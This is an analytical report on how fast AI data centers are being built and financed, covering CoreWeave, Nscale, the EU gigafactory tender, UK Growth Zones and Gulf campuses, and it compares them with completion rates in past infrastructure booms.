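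Vineland was built quickly despite the delays, and DataOne missed its schedule mainly because the schedule was close to impossible. Knuhtsen and colleagues put the time to 50 MW at 10–11 months, which they call "still very fast relative to industry standards", and note that a data center can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery. The first building at Abilene, with 103 MW, took 12 months from the start of vertical construction, the shortest time Cleanview had measured.

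The comparison depends on the start date, though. Epoch AI saw land being cleared in Vineland at the end of May 2024, nine months before the announcement, and counting from then makes the total about 20 months. Abilene's first building, which has twice the power, took 16 months from land clearing. Work at Vineland may have paused after the clearing, so the time from the announcement is probably the better measure of how fast DataOne builds. The time from clearing is more useful to a forecaster who has just seen a site being cleared.

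Progress slowed after the first 50 MW. In July 2026, Epoch AI saw several new chillers that did not yet appear to be connected, and it left its estimate at 50 MW. Power is a likely obstacle to further growth. DataOne had ordered 36 gas engines totaling about 400 MW, but the current plan instead uses Bloom Energy fuel cells, with about 250 MW guaranteed. The city issued two stop-construction orders, alleging that work on the fuel cells and a gas tank had begun without approval, according to WHYY's *City of Vineland, N.J. issues stop-work order to parts of data center*. It also approved a site plan that includes the fuel cells and the tank, according to WHYY's *Vineland planning board approves 2nd phase of 300-megawatt data center plan*. The approval removes one obstacle, but DataOne still has to install and test another set of unfamiliar equipment.

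### CoreWeave's contracted and active power

In CoreWeave's reports, "contracted power" means the power the company has arranged to use, mostly by leasing space from developers such as Core Scientific, and "active power" means the part that is running. Contracted power can include power that no customer has ordered. In November 2025, CoreWeave still had more than 1 GW of its 2.9 GW available to sell. It reports customer orders separately as "revenue backlog", which it defines as depending on its ability to deliver the capacity, according to Pulse 2.0's *CoreWeave*.

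The table's mid-2025 figures are from CoreWeave's *Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), and its mid-2026 figures are from The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Reports $2.58 Billion Q2 2026 Revenue Amid Infrastructure Expansion*.

| End of | Active (GW) | Contracted (GW) | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 0.47 | 2.2 | 21% |
| September 2025 | 0.59 | 2.9 | 20% |
| June 2026 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 41% |
| September 2026 | Over 1.7 | Over 4.6 | 37% |

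CoreWeave turned on about 200 MW in the last quarter but signed contracts for more than 900 MW, so the active share of its contracted power fell. This share can fall because a company is signing contracts faster, even if it builds as well as before. The active power added each quarter is a better measure of delivery.

By that measure, CoreWeave was ahead of its original guidance. It had expected 1.7 GW of active power by the end of 2026 and passed that figure by the end of September. It now expects over 1.85 GW, a target that EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Keeps Expansion Target as Voters Back Data-Center Limits* (2026) also reports. CoreWeave will probably reach it, since it would need to add no more than 150 MW in the fourth quarter, less than it added in the third.

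Some of that growth was capacity that had been due in 2025. Denton added 195 MW between the end of 2025 and July 2026, a little under a quarter of the roughly 850 MW CoreWeave added in the first nine months of 2026. A project that slips past the end of the year lowers that year's total and raises the next, so judging a builder by its 2026 growth alone would partly reward it for its delays in 2025.

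CoreWeave has yet to turn on about 2.9 GW of its contracted power, which would take about two and a half years at the average pace of those nine months. The pace may rise as larger sites open, but more than 1.3 GW of the contracted power is outside the United States, in countries including India, Indonesia and Spain. Global Data Center Hub points out that CoreWeave has not said how much of this overseas power is running, and that grid connections and permits there are largely outside the company's control.

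### Anthropic's contract with Nscale

AI companies often depend on builders that are new to this work, as they did at Denton, Vineland and Abilene. According to iNews24, a Korean news site, the *Financial Times* concluded in October 2026 that AI companies in a hurry for computing power had turned to inexperienced suppliers without scrutinizing their projects or finances enough. Using new builders was at least partly reasonable, because established developers can build only so much at once. A new builder that delivers six months late may still finish before an experienced one that isn't available yet.

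Anthropic's contract for 460 MW at Nscale's Monarch campus in West Virginia carries more risk than Denton did, because Nscale has not secured the financing to build or equip the first building. The contract is worth $45 billion over six years, more than 40% of Nscale's $103 billion revenue backlog. *Huang told Nscale to ‘try less sleep’* (Dina, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report on the filings for Nscale's planned stock-market listing, which disclose both the lack of financing and Anthropic's right to end the contract if Nscale misses a deadline for securing it. According to iNews24, Anthropic may also be able to leave if Nscale delivers late.

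Nscale signed the contract weeks before it planned to list its shares in New York (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*). A large customer helps a company attract investors and lenders, even when the customer's commitment is conditional. If the 460 MW is IT power, building and equipping it would cost about $17.5 billion at Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, while Anthropic would pay an average of $7.5 billion a year. Lenders should find that attractive, but they can't rely on the income if Anthropic can leave before the loan is in place, and Anthropic may leave if there is no loan.

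Nvidia could break this circle by guaranteeing billions of dollars of debt for the project, which it was in talks to do in late October. Under the proposed deal, if Nscale fell behind on paying for construction, Nvidia would temporarily take control of the site, help sell it and look for another tenant. The companies had not signed the deal by October 31. A guarantee would make the financing more likely, but it would do little about late equipment or slow installation, which caused much of the delay at Vineland.

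Anthropic may not use its right to leave even if Nscale misses a deadline. CoreWeave's customer at Denton accepted a later date, and a tenant that leaves has to find the same capacity elsewhere, which was getting more expensive in 2026. CoreWeave said its prices rose about 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter. Anthropic was also discussing a second $45 billion contract with Nscale, for another building on the same campus, which suggests that it would rather wait than leave. The exit right gives Anthropic a way to renegotiate and protects it if prices fall. Until Nscale has its financing, though, the 460 MW is much less certain than Denton's capacity was when it ran late.

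## Government pledges in Europe and the Gulf

Nscale, the neocloud that still has to finance its West Virginia campus, was also OpenAI's partner on Stargate UK and Stargate Norway. By April 2026, OpenAI had paused the UK project and dropped the Norwegian one. Since early 2025, governments have backed much larger plans, mostly without building anything themselves. The EU offers to buy computing time, and Britain offers faster grid connections and cheaper electricity. The Gulf states have the money but need American permission to import the chips.

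| Program | Announced | Pledge | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | February 2025 | €20 billion, later about €30 billion | No builders chosen; construction due to start in 2027 |
| UK AI Growth Zones | January 2025 | At least £28 billion of private investment | Five zones designated |
| Stargate UK | September 2025 | 8,000 chips, later up to 31,000 | Paused in April 2026 |
| French investment pledges | February 2025 | €109 billion | Largest campus planned for 2028 |
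| Stargate Norway | July 2025 | 230 MW | Dropped by OpenAI by April 2026 |
| Abu Dhabi campus | May 2025 | 5 GW, with 200 MW in 2026 | US approval for up to 35,000 chips, November 2025 |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | May 2025 | 1.9 GW by 2030 | US approval for up to 35,000 chips, November 2025 |

### The EU's gigafactories: 18 months from pledge to tender

In February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced that the EU would mobilize €20 billion for several AI gigafactories, data centers with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The Commission said the money would come from private investors and member states as well as from the EU and its lending arm, the European Investment Bank, so the €20 billion was partly a target for what others would invest.

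The Commission then asked who might want to build an AI gigafactory. The European Commission's *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest in the European AI Gigafactories* (2025) reports that, by June, 76 respondents had proposed 60 sites in 16 countries and at least three million chips. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies were ready to invest more than €230 billion. She added that this "does not mean that all of them will materialise" (Euronews, 2025).

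Her caution was sensible, because the replies were not binding. They didn't even require a study fee, as a large-load request in Texas does. The proposals were also smaller than the Commission had in mind. If they totaled close to three million chips, the average was about 40,000, well under half the size of the gigafactories von der Leyen had described.

The Commission planned to publish the formal call in the last quarter of 2025 through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), the body the EU and its member states use to buy supercomputers. But EuroHPC JU's mandate did not cover gigafactories, so the law had to change first. The Council of the EU extended the mandate on January 16, 2026, and EuroHPC JU opened the call on July 30, about seven months after the planned quarter ended.

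National budgets caused further delay. Each country that wanted a gigafactory had to promise money before the call opened. EuroHPC JU let governments that had not finished their 2026 budgets make a provisional promise and confirm it six weeks before bids were due. EAIF (2026), an industry group, had warned in March that countries would find the timetable hard to meet. By the time the call opened, eighteen countries, including Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland, had signed the joint purchasing agreement, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform.

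EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) set the deadline for bids at November 12. On October 22, the deadline was extended to December 3, and Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had received no offers. The lack of offers alone is weak evidence that companies had lost interest, because three weeks remained before the original deadline and bidders for contracts of this size tend to submit at the last minute.

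On November 5, EuroHPC JU again extended the deadline for bids on the four medium-size gigafactories, this time to February 4, 2027, so that all member states could finish their budget procedures and commit their money (*EuroHPC JU's Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia (2026)*). It kept the December 3 deadline for the three large ones. If governments still have to confirm their promises six weeks before the deadline, they now have until December 24. Some governments were evidently not ready to pay their share 21 months after the original announcement.

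### What the EU has committed

By July 2026, the €20 billion had grown to about €30 billion. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, reported that the EU and its member states would provide around €10 billion and private investors the rest. Most of the public money depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028 and which member states have yet to agree on. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the firm EU commitment at only about €1 billion.

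EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) divides the program into two phases. The sizes below are minimums, and member states must at least match the EU's funding.

| | Each medium site | Each large site | All seven (4 medium, 3 large) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase: H100-equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 |
| First phase: EU money | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
| Second phase: total H100-equivalents | 75,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 |
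| Second phase: further EU money, if budgeted | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million | Up to €4 billion |
| Second phase: total IT power | 120 MW | 150 MW | 930 MW |

Even with matching funds, the public money planned for the first phase is only €2 billion, or about 7% of the €30 billion. Builders also can't spend it on construction. The EU will pay as a customer, buying computing time over five years, and the payments start only when a site has passed a technical audit and is ready to operate. A medium gigafactory would get about €40 million a year from the EU and its host country together:

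(€100 million + €100 million) ÷ 5 years = €40 million a year

EuroHPC JU estimates that a complete gigafactory will cost at least €4–5 billion. A government contract should help a builder borrow, since governments rarely default on this kind of purchase. But the builder has to raise the money for the site and the chips first, and the EU's share can't exceed 17% of the cost of computing equipment in either phase. To qualify for the full €100 million, the builder of a medium site would have to spend about €590 million on equipment (€100 million ÷ 0.17).

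Private customers therefore have to pay for most of the capacity, and there is a dispute over which companies should be allowed to rent it. EuroHPC JU requires a European-controlled company to lead each consortium and wants the site to run on European-controlled software within four years of opening. It also allows foreign cloud companies to rent capacity, partly because they can make a new site commercially viable. EAIF objected that hyperscalers should not benefit from a public program meant to reduce their dominance. The objection fits the program's purpose, but excluding hyperscalers would probably leave some sites without a customer large enough to satisfy lenders, because few European companies could commit to renting tens of thousands of chips for years.

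### How large the gigafactories would be

The seven gigafactories would be small next to the largest American campuses. Together, they need only 220,000 H100-equivalents in their first phase, fewer than the first two buildings at Abilene held at the end of 2025. At full size, they need 600,000 in total, fewer than the number in the six Abilene buildings Oracle had delivered by September 2026.

The unit also makes the target easier to reach than it sounds. Von der Leyen's target of 100,000 advanced chips has become 100,000 H100-equivalents, and each of Nvidia's newer chips counts as more than two H100s. A builder could therefore meet the minimum with fewer than 50,000 of the newer chips. EuroHPC JU says it uses the H100 only for comparison and will favor bidders who install the latest hardware.

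The EU's power requirement implies larger sites than its chip requirement does. At Abilene's ratio of about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt, the 120 MW required of a medium site would support nearly 150,000 H100-equivalents, twice the chip minimum. Builders who use all the required power for recent chips will deliver much more computing than the EU asks for. But EuroHPC JU lets a bidder justify a lower power figure, so a site could meet the chip target with well under 120 MW.

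The gigafactories are separate from the EU's 19 AI factories, which are smaller and attached to its public supercomputers. JUPITER in Germany, the most powerful of these systems, has about 24,000 H100-equivalents, less than a fifth as many as one Abilene building. It was the fifth-fastest supercomputer in the world in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU. That ranking leaves out most corporate AI data centers because their owners rarely enter them.

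Several AI factories were still getting their machines in 2026. HammerHAI, another German system, was due to start operating in the second half of the year (EuroHPC JU (2026)). Bulgaria's system was further behind. EuroHPC JU's *Acquisition, delivery, installation and maintenance of hardware and software of Discoverer++* (2026) set a June 12 deadline for bids, with installation in Sofia planned by the end of the year. Counting all 19 AI factories as operating would therefore be wrong, and confusing them with gigafactories would credit the EU with large sites it has not started to build.

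### When the first gigafactory could open

EuroHPC JU planned to choose the builders in early 2027 and gives them up to 18 months from signing a contract to start operating. That fits the mid-2028 goal reported in Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). The medium sites are unlikely to meet that goal if their builders take the full 18 months. The original plan left about three months between the deadline and the selection. The same interval after February 4 would put the selection in May 2027 and the opening around November 2028.

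A builder could finish sooner, because the first phase needs only 15–30 MW at a medium site and 20–50 MW at a large one, so a bidder that already has a powered shell might only have to install chips. That bidder would have good reason to hurry, since the public payments begin when the site opens. A bidder starting on empty land would find 18 months tight, although the 103 MW first building at Abilene took about 16 months.

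The second phase can't have a firm date yet because it depends on the new EU budget, which starts in January 2028 at the earliest. Builders get up to 12 months to expand once the EU makes the money available. Gigafactories could reach full size before 2029 only if member states agree on the budget on time and EuroHPC JU signs the second contracts almost immediately. Private investors could go ahead sooner, but the EU's program would not be the reason for that extra capacity.

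### Britain's AI Growth Zones

In January 2025, the British government promised to designate AI Growth Zones, where data-center developers would get help with planning permission and access to the grid. By early 2026, it had designated five. According to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, the zones were expected to attract at least £28 billion in private investment. £28 billion would pay for a little under 1 GW of fully equipped capacity, at about $1.30 to the pound and Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt.

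| Zone | Main sites | What the government has announced |
|---|---|---|
| Oxfordshire | Culham | 100 MW at first, with plans for 500 MW |
| North East England | Blyth and Cobalt Park | Home of Stargate UK, now paused |
| North Wales | Anglesey and Trawsfynydd | 3,450 jobs |
| South Wales | Bridgend and others | Part of the same package of grid and electricity support |
| Lanarkshire, Scotland | A 9,000-acre campus | Up to 500 MW, using renewable power on site |

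The UK government's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* calls connecting these sites to the grid the "single biggest blocker" for the program. In response, ministers promised to give the zones priority for connections and to let developers build their own high-voltage equipment, according to another statement to the UK Parliament. Priority moves a project up the queue but adds no capacity to the lines, so the benefit depends on how much spare power is available near each site. A developer that builds its own lines still has to connect them to a network that can supply the load.

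Queues were still long in 2026, and planning approvals in most zones were slower than the government had promised, according to Barbour ABI, which tracks construction projects. At Nscale's Loughton site, outside the zones, the wait extends into the 2030s.

The government and the UK Atomic Energy Authority set out to find a private partner to develop the Culham site, as Computer Weekly reported, so the 500 MW planned there did not yet have a developer. South Oxfordshire, where Culham lies, granted one relevant planning permission in 2025, down from five in 2024 and eight in 2023, according to Data Centre Review's *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests*. Numbers this small could easily fall by chance, and one large campus would matter more than several small buildings, but designation as an AI Growth Zone had apparently not yet brought a rush of applications.

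The on-site renewable power planned for the Lanarkshire campus could reduce its need for the grid but probably can't eliminate it. If wind turbines there averaged 30% of their maximum output, an illustrative figure, running 500 MW of computing around the clock would take nearly 1.7 GW of turbines. The campus would still need storage or a grid connection for calm weather.

The government's own account is more positive. It reported meeting 38 of the 50 commitments in its AI plan within a year, according to the law firm CMS, which also lists the five designated zones among the achievements. Both claims can be true while little data-center capacity is running, because the government can designate a zone years before any building there receives power. Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?* reports that Andy Burnham's government has since set up an AI taskforce whose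 chair, Lord Vallance, reports directly to the prime minister. This direct line may help when departments, developers and grid companies disagree over a site.

### Stargate UK and Stargate Norway

OpenAI announced Stargate UK with Nvidia and Nscale in September 2025. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* reports that the project was based on a memorandum of understanding with the government. Such a memorandum usually doesn't oblige either side to build. The first chips, up to 8,000, were due in the first quarter of 2026 (Quinn, *OpenAI Pauses Plans for Stargate UK*). On April 9, 2026, OpenAI said it was pausing the project.

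Stargate UK was small by the standards of the American program. The ratio of power to chips at Core Scientific's Marble site gives the following figures:

First phase: 8,000 chips × (37 MW ÷ 15,000 chips) ≈ 20 MW
Possible expansion: 31,000 chips × (37 MW ÷ 15,000 chips) ≈ 76 MW

The whole project would have needed less power than one building at Abilene. Its pause matters more as evidence about the growth zones, where the government had hoped cheaper electricity and faster connections would attract companies like OpenAI.

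OpenAI blamed energy costs and regulation for its decision to pause the Stargate UK data center. It said it would go ahead "when the right conditions" allowed long-term investment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) reported that the regulatory complaint was about copyright rules for AI and that OpenAI gave no date for restarting.

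High electricity prices are a disadvantage, but they don't seem to be enough to explain the decision alone. If British power cost an illustrative $100 per megawatt-hour more than power elsewhere, a gigawatt used around the clock would cost about $0.9 billion more a year. Epoch AI's figure for building and equipping that gigawatt is $38 billion, or $7.6 billion a year over five years, so the extra electricity would add about 12%. That would matter to a company choosing between countries, but one that badly needed the capacity might well pay it.

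The government's discount would cover only part of such a difference. It could save a 500 MW data center in eligible areas up to £80 million a year, or about £18 per megawatt-hour at full use.

OpenAI's withdrawal from a project in Norway also suggests that energy prices were not the only reason for the British pause. Stargate Norway, announced in July 2025, was planned as a 230 MW site near Narvik, in a region with plentiful hydropower and some of the cheapest electricity in Europe. Nscale and the Norwegian industrial company Aker were to build it, with a target of 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. OpenAI dropped the project around the time it paused the British one. Bloomberg connected the British pause to OpenAI's efforts to limit spending before a planned stock-market listing, an explanation that fits both cases better than energy prices do.

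Despite OpenAI's exit, another tenant may use much of what Nscale and Aker are building near Narvik, since Microsoft's large rental deal with Nscale includes capacity in Norway. A similar outcome seems less likely in Britain, where another company would face the same electricity prices.

### France's €109 billion

At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, more than five times the EU's pledge. Private and foreign investors were to provide almost all of it. The United Arab Emirates planned to spend €30–50 billion on a campus of up to 1 GW, and the Canadian investment company Brookfield planned to spend €20 billion. The €109 billion total was imprecise, since the UAE's share, its largest component, could vary by €20 billion.

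The money Macron announced would pay for about 3 GW of fully equipped data centers at Epoch AI's cost estimate if it all went to them. Some was for other purposes, and companies planned to spend it over several years. Macron could announce the total without asking parliament for a budget or running a tender, which is one reason the French figure appeared complete on the first day while the EU is still collecting bids.

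The French state had identified 35 data-center sites for investors and promised faster grid connections. France also has more spare low-carbon electricity than most of its neighbors because of its nuclear plants. By May 2025, the Emirati campus had become a 1.4 GW project near Paris, backed by the Abu Dhabi investment fund MGX, the French public bank Bpifrance, the AI company Mistral and Nvidia. The partners planned to start construction in the second half of 2026 and open in 2028, so a forecast for 2026 or 2027 should include none of the project's capacity, even if it stays on schedule.

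France's planned contribution to the EU gigafactories is a better guide to how much public money it expects to spend. Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories* puts it at €100 million, which is the minimum national share for the first phase of one medium gigafactory, or half the minimum for a large one. Several countries can, however, pool their money for a single project.

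### Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia

The largest foreign campus in the Stargate program is in Abu Dhabi. During President Donald Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced a 5 GW AI campus, to be built by G42, an Emirati AI company. A week later, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a 1 GW project that is part of the campus's 5 GW. They planned to open its first 200 MW in 2026.

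Abu Dhabi's state-backed funds could pay for the project, so G42 did not need to find investors or wait for a public tender. But it needed American chips, and the US government has required licenses to export advanced AI chips to the Gulf since 2023. US officials worried that China might obtain the technology or use the computing power. Approval also depended on a wider political bargain, in which the UAE agreed to finance data centers in the United States at least as large as those it builds at home.

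The Commerce Department approved the first large sales to G42 in November 2025, six months after the campus was announced. It allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. At Marble's ratio, those chips would need much less than 200 MW:

35,000 chips × (37 MW ÷ 15,000 chips) ≈ 86 MW

The approval therefore covered less than half of the first phase if the 200 MW is IT power, and about 60% if it is facility power, assuming Epoch AI's ratio of 1.4 between facility and IT power. American companies working at the site, such as Oracle, can apply for their own licenses, so G42's limit did not cap the whole campus. But 5 GW would require many times more chips, and the companies would need further approvals for most of them.

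G42 said in October 2025 that the first 200 MW was on track for 2026. An owner's statement about its own schedule is weak evidence, as the cases in Texas and New Jersey showed, and G42 made this one a month before it had permission to buy the chips. But construction can continue while licensing is under way, so G42 could have a powered shell finished by the end of 2026 and truthfully call it "delivered", even if most of the chips arrived later.

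Saudi Arabia set up Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund, in the same month that Abu Dhabi announced its campus. Humain aimed to have 1.9 GW of data-center capacity by 2030. Nvidia agreed to supply it with several hundred thousand chips over five years, starting with 18,000. Humain also announced plans with AMD and with xAI, which wanted to use a 500 MW data center in Saudi Arabia.

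The US government licensed 35,000 chips for Humain, the same number it allowed G42 on the same day. This was almost twice what Humain needed for its first order from Nvidia, so the license did not prevent it from starting. But the chips would use only about 86 MW, less than 5% of the capacity planned for 2030. Humain needs more licenses to grow further, and a future administration could refuse them or make them conditional.

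### How each kind of delay works

Procurement delays come before construction, and outsiders can see most of them. The EU had to change a regulation, persuade governments to promise money and write a tender before it could choose a builder. By May 2027, a plausible date for choosing the medium sites, more than two years will have passed since von der Leyen's announcement. These steps protect taxpayers from paying for a project like Data City, because EuroHPC JU checks each bidder and pays nothing until a site works. Forecasters can also use the published deadlines to rule out dates that are too early.

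Public money causes a second delay when it depends on a future budget. A consortium bidding for a gigafactory has to plan for the full site now but does not know whether the EU will fund the expansion. A cautious lender would probably finance the first phase and wait for the budget before financing the rest. The EU could therefore get seven small sites by 2029 and few of the large ones it announced.

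Grid connection delays are harder for a government to fix with money or a new law. Britain can put a data center ahead of other users, but, like Santa Clara, it can't quickly build the missing lines and substations. A British developer may also have less built while it waits than the Santa Clara landlords did, because it might not start building until it knows when the power will arrive.

Export licenses affect the last and most expensive stage, installing the chips. Land clearing, construction and power connection can go ahead without a license, so a campus can make rapid visible progress and still have no chips to run. Once granted, a license can release tens of thousands of chips at once, and the capacity may then appear within months. Satellite images can show the buildings and chillers but not whether Washington will grant a license, so they are a poor guide to whether a campus will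 sit empty or fill quickly.

One project can face all four delays. A gigafactory builder that wins its tender must still get a grid connection, raise money for the second phase and buy its chips, most likely from an American company. European countries currently have easier access to those chips than the Gulf states do, but that could change. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule limiting exports to many EU members, but the Trump administration withdrew it that May, before it took effect.

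## Earlier infrastructure booms: what was announced and what was built

Nobody can yet calculate what share of the AI data centers announced in 2025 will be built, because most of the capacity is not due until 2028 or later. Earlier booms in railways and power plants ended long ago, and for several of them there are counts of both what was planned and what was completed. The share completed ranges from 3% to nearly 80%. Much of that variation comes from differences in how far along the projects were when the count began and how long builders had to finish them.

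### British railways in the 1840s

A British railway company needed an Act of Parliament before it could force landowners to sell, so the Acts record planned mileage. Parliament sanctioned 805 miles of line in 1844 and 2,700 in 1845, according to The Peel Web, a history site. Approvals peaked in 1846 and totaled more than 9,000 miles from 1844 through 1847, but companies never built roughly a third of those miles.

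The other two-thirds took years to build. The working network grew from about 2,200 miles in 1844 to about 6,000 in 1850. Even if every new mile came from those Acts, companies had finished only about 40% of the authorized mileage three years after the boom's last approvals.

Lack of money stopped many of the lines. Investors typically paid about a tenth of a share's price at first, and the company could demand the rest as construction went on. According to the history website Railway Mania, investors struggled to make these payments and companies abandoned many schemes. Share prices fell by 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849, so few people wanted to invest more. Some lines duplicated a rival's route, and companies could drop them after a merger.

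Two-thirds is high for a boom, partly because the count includes only railways authorized by an Act, which was closer to a construction permit than to a press release. Promoters proposed hundreds of railways, and many of the proposals never became Acts.

### Gas plants around 2000

In the mid-1990s, American states began letting independent companies compete with utilities to generate electricity. Developers planned hundreds of gigawatts of "merchant" plants, which sell power at market prices with no guaranteed return. *Restructured Electricity Markets* (2002), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the GAO, covers plants of all kinds as of the end of 2001. Over 80% of the capacity was gas-fired.

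| Status at the end of 2001 | GW | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Built since 1995 | 114 | 17% |
| Under construction | 123 | 18% |
| Tabled or canceled | 104 | 15% |
| Still in planning | About 349 | 51% |
| Total proposed or added | 690 | |

If developers had finished everything under construction and nothing else, the completion rate would have been 34%. *Excessive Entry and Investment in Deregulated Markets* (Hill, 2016) reports a net addition of over 250 GW of gas-fired capacity between 1999 and 2006. Assuming gas made up 80% of GAO's total, that is about 45% of the gas capacity in it, but the addition includes some plants that developers proposed after 2001. The true rate was therefore probably between a third and a half.

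Sansom and Schaal's *Why it happened?* dates the start of a rush of power plant cancellations to October 29, 2001, when federal regulators announced an investigation of the energy company Enron. Merchant developers had been planning 380 GW of capacity, about half the size of the existing US fleet, and they gave up almost a quarter of it within six months. An industry consultant quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2002) estimated that companies had canceled or postponed another 82 GW between January and July 2002. Modern Power Systems' *Plant construction hits record levels* puts the total for the year at over 175 GW.

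Those 175 GW and GAO's 104 GW add up to 279 GW, about 40% of the 690 GW. The total is rough because the two counts come from different sources and some of the projects were only on hold. Still, a forecaster who took the 15% cancellation rate at the end of 2001 as typical would have been badly wrong a year later.

Yet builders also completed a record 54 GW in 2002, about three-quarters of what the industry had expected for the year. The loss of credit mostly hit plants not yet started, and those under construction largely went ahead. Cutting forecasts in line with the cancellations would have been much too pessimistic for 2002, though not for the years after it.

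Platt, in *Boom-Bust and Financial Pressures in the Energy Industries*, lists high gas prices and too many plants in places such as Texas and New England as problems alongside credit. GAO found that developers had proposed about 118 GW of plants in California, Pennsylvania and Texas, where the official forecast had called for about 26 GW by 2004. Demand grew faster than forecast, but not nearly enough to require all the proposed plants.

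### Coal plants in the 2000s

The US Department of Energy's National Energy Technology Laboratory regularly listed proposed coal plants and later compared its old lists with what companies had built. Its 2002 list had 36,161 MW due by 2007, but companies had completed 4,478 MW of coal capacity by then, or 12% (Shuster, *Tracking New Coal-Fired Power Plants*, 2008). The same list had 11,455 MW due in 2005, when companies completed 329 MW, or 3% (Shuster, 2012 edition).

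These are on-time rates, so a plant that opened a year late counts as a failure. Global Energy Monitor's *What happened to the 151 proposed coal plants?* tracks the 151 projects on the laboratory's May 2007 list for much longer, until September 2017. By then, 41 (27%) were operating and companies had canceled, abandoned or shelved the other 110. But several of the 41, such as the Warrior Run plant in Maryland, were already running in 2007, so the rate for plants that still had to be built was lower than 27%.

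Shuster attributed the delays and cancellations to rising construction costs and uncertainty about climate regulation. Cheap shale gas later removed much of the reason to build coal plants. Because a coal plant takes years to permit and build, costs, rules and fuel prices could easily become less favorable before it was finished.

The coal lists also divide projects by stage, and this breakdown is more useful than the overall rate. Companies canceled 2,890 MW between December 2010 and January 2012.

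| Stage | Capacity in December 2010 (MW) | Canceled by January 2012 (MW) | Share canceled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 17,385 | 1,565 | 9% |
| Permitted | 6,446 | 1,325 | 21% |
| Near or under construction | 7,939 | 0 | 0% |

Surprisingly, companies canceled permitted projects at more than twice the rate of announced ones. One year of data can't establish a pattern, and in the first half of 2008 nearly all the cancellations were of announced projects. A plausible explanation is that a company that has its permits must soon decide whether to spend large sums, whereas it can leave an announced project on a list for years at almost no cost. A low cancellation rate among early projects may only mean that their developers have not had to decide yet.

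### Power plants waiting for grid connections

New power plants go through connection queues much like those for data centers. In *Queued Up*, Rand, Manderlink and colleagues (2025) compiled records from grid operators and utilities that cover about 97% of US generating capacity. Of the projects that applied between 2000 and 2019, 19% were operating by the end of 2024. They made up only 13% of the proposed capacity, so larger projects were less likely to finish. Developers had withdrawn 77% of the capacity, and most of the other 10% was still waiting.

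The rates barely changed with another year of data. According to the American Public Power Association, 13% of the capacity requested between 2000 and 2020 was online by the end of 2025. The share of projects online was about 19%, according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Grid Connection and Congestion Management*. Every project in these counts had at least five years to finish. The typical plant completed in 2024 took 55 months from request to operation, up from 22 months in 2008.

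The share of capacity completed also varied by technology and place, at 17% for gas plants, 5% for batteries and 22% for all projects in Texas. Developers in Texas don't have to pay for upgrades to the wider grid. Elsewhere, those costs can make a project unaffordable once the studies are finished. Developers also withdraw because they can't find a buyer for the power, a permit or a lender. Recent reforms have pushed out others by requiring larger deposits and more control of the site, and developers withdrew more than 700 GW in 2024.

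Signing a connection agreement raised the odds considerably but did not make completion likely. For agreements signed between 2000 and 2021, 42% of the capacity was operating by the end of 2024 and 43% had withdrawn. Among agreements with a known outcome, then, about half the capacity got built:

271 GW operating ÷ (271 GW operating + 281 GW withdrawn) ≈ 49%

The 13% understates the chance that a serious project succeeds, because power-plant developers file duplicate requests too.

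### Fiber-optic networks: built and then unused

In the late 1990s, telecom companies laid tens of millions of miles of optical fiber in the United States, but most of it carried no traffic. Estimates of the share in use were commonly below 5% in the early 2000s.

Digging the trench is the expensive part of laying fiber-optic cable, so it made sense for companies to install many more strands than they needed at first. New equipment then allowed each strand to carry far more data. Companies had also relied on a claim that internet traffic was doubling about every hundred days, when it was doubling about once a year. Prices collapsed, and Global Crossing and WorldCom, two of the largest network owners, went bankrupt in 2002.

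A forecast of how much fiber telecom companies would lay could have been accurate while a forecast of their revenue was badly wrong. In the gas boom, both kinds of forecast could have failed, because developers dropped more than half the plants they had planned and still built too many. Hill found that generating capacity rose to record levels relative to electricity sales in the states that had opened their markets, and that a string of plant owners went bankrupt. He estimates that excess investment cost the economy $11.2 billion between 1998 and 2013, and blames cheap credit and developers who copied one another without good information about demand.

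Powered shells are probably the closest AI equivalent to unused fiber, because both outlast the equipment attached to them. A glut of installed chips would be more damaging, because chips don't stay useful as long as fiber, which telecom companies could still use a decade later. The empty buildings in Santa Clara don't fit either comparison well, because they lack both power and tenants.

A glut would affect the count of operational capacity mainly by discouraging the next round of projects. The chips already installed would still exist, but lenders and tenants would have less reason to pay for more.

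### How AI data centers differ

The biggest AI companies can pay for much of what they build, while merchant power developers depended on lenders. *Buying an Option to Build*, a study of the gas boom by Ludwigson, Rusco and Walls, suggests that this difference matters. It followed 1,907 North American power projects for thirty months in the early 2000s and separated those owned by utilities from those owned by independent companies.

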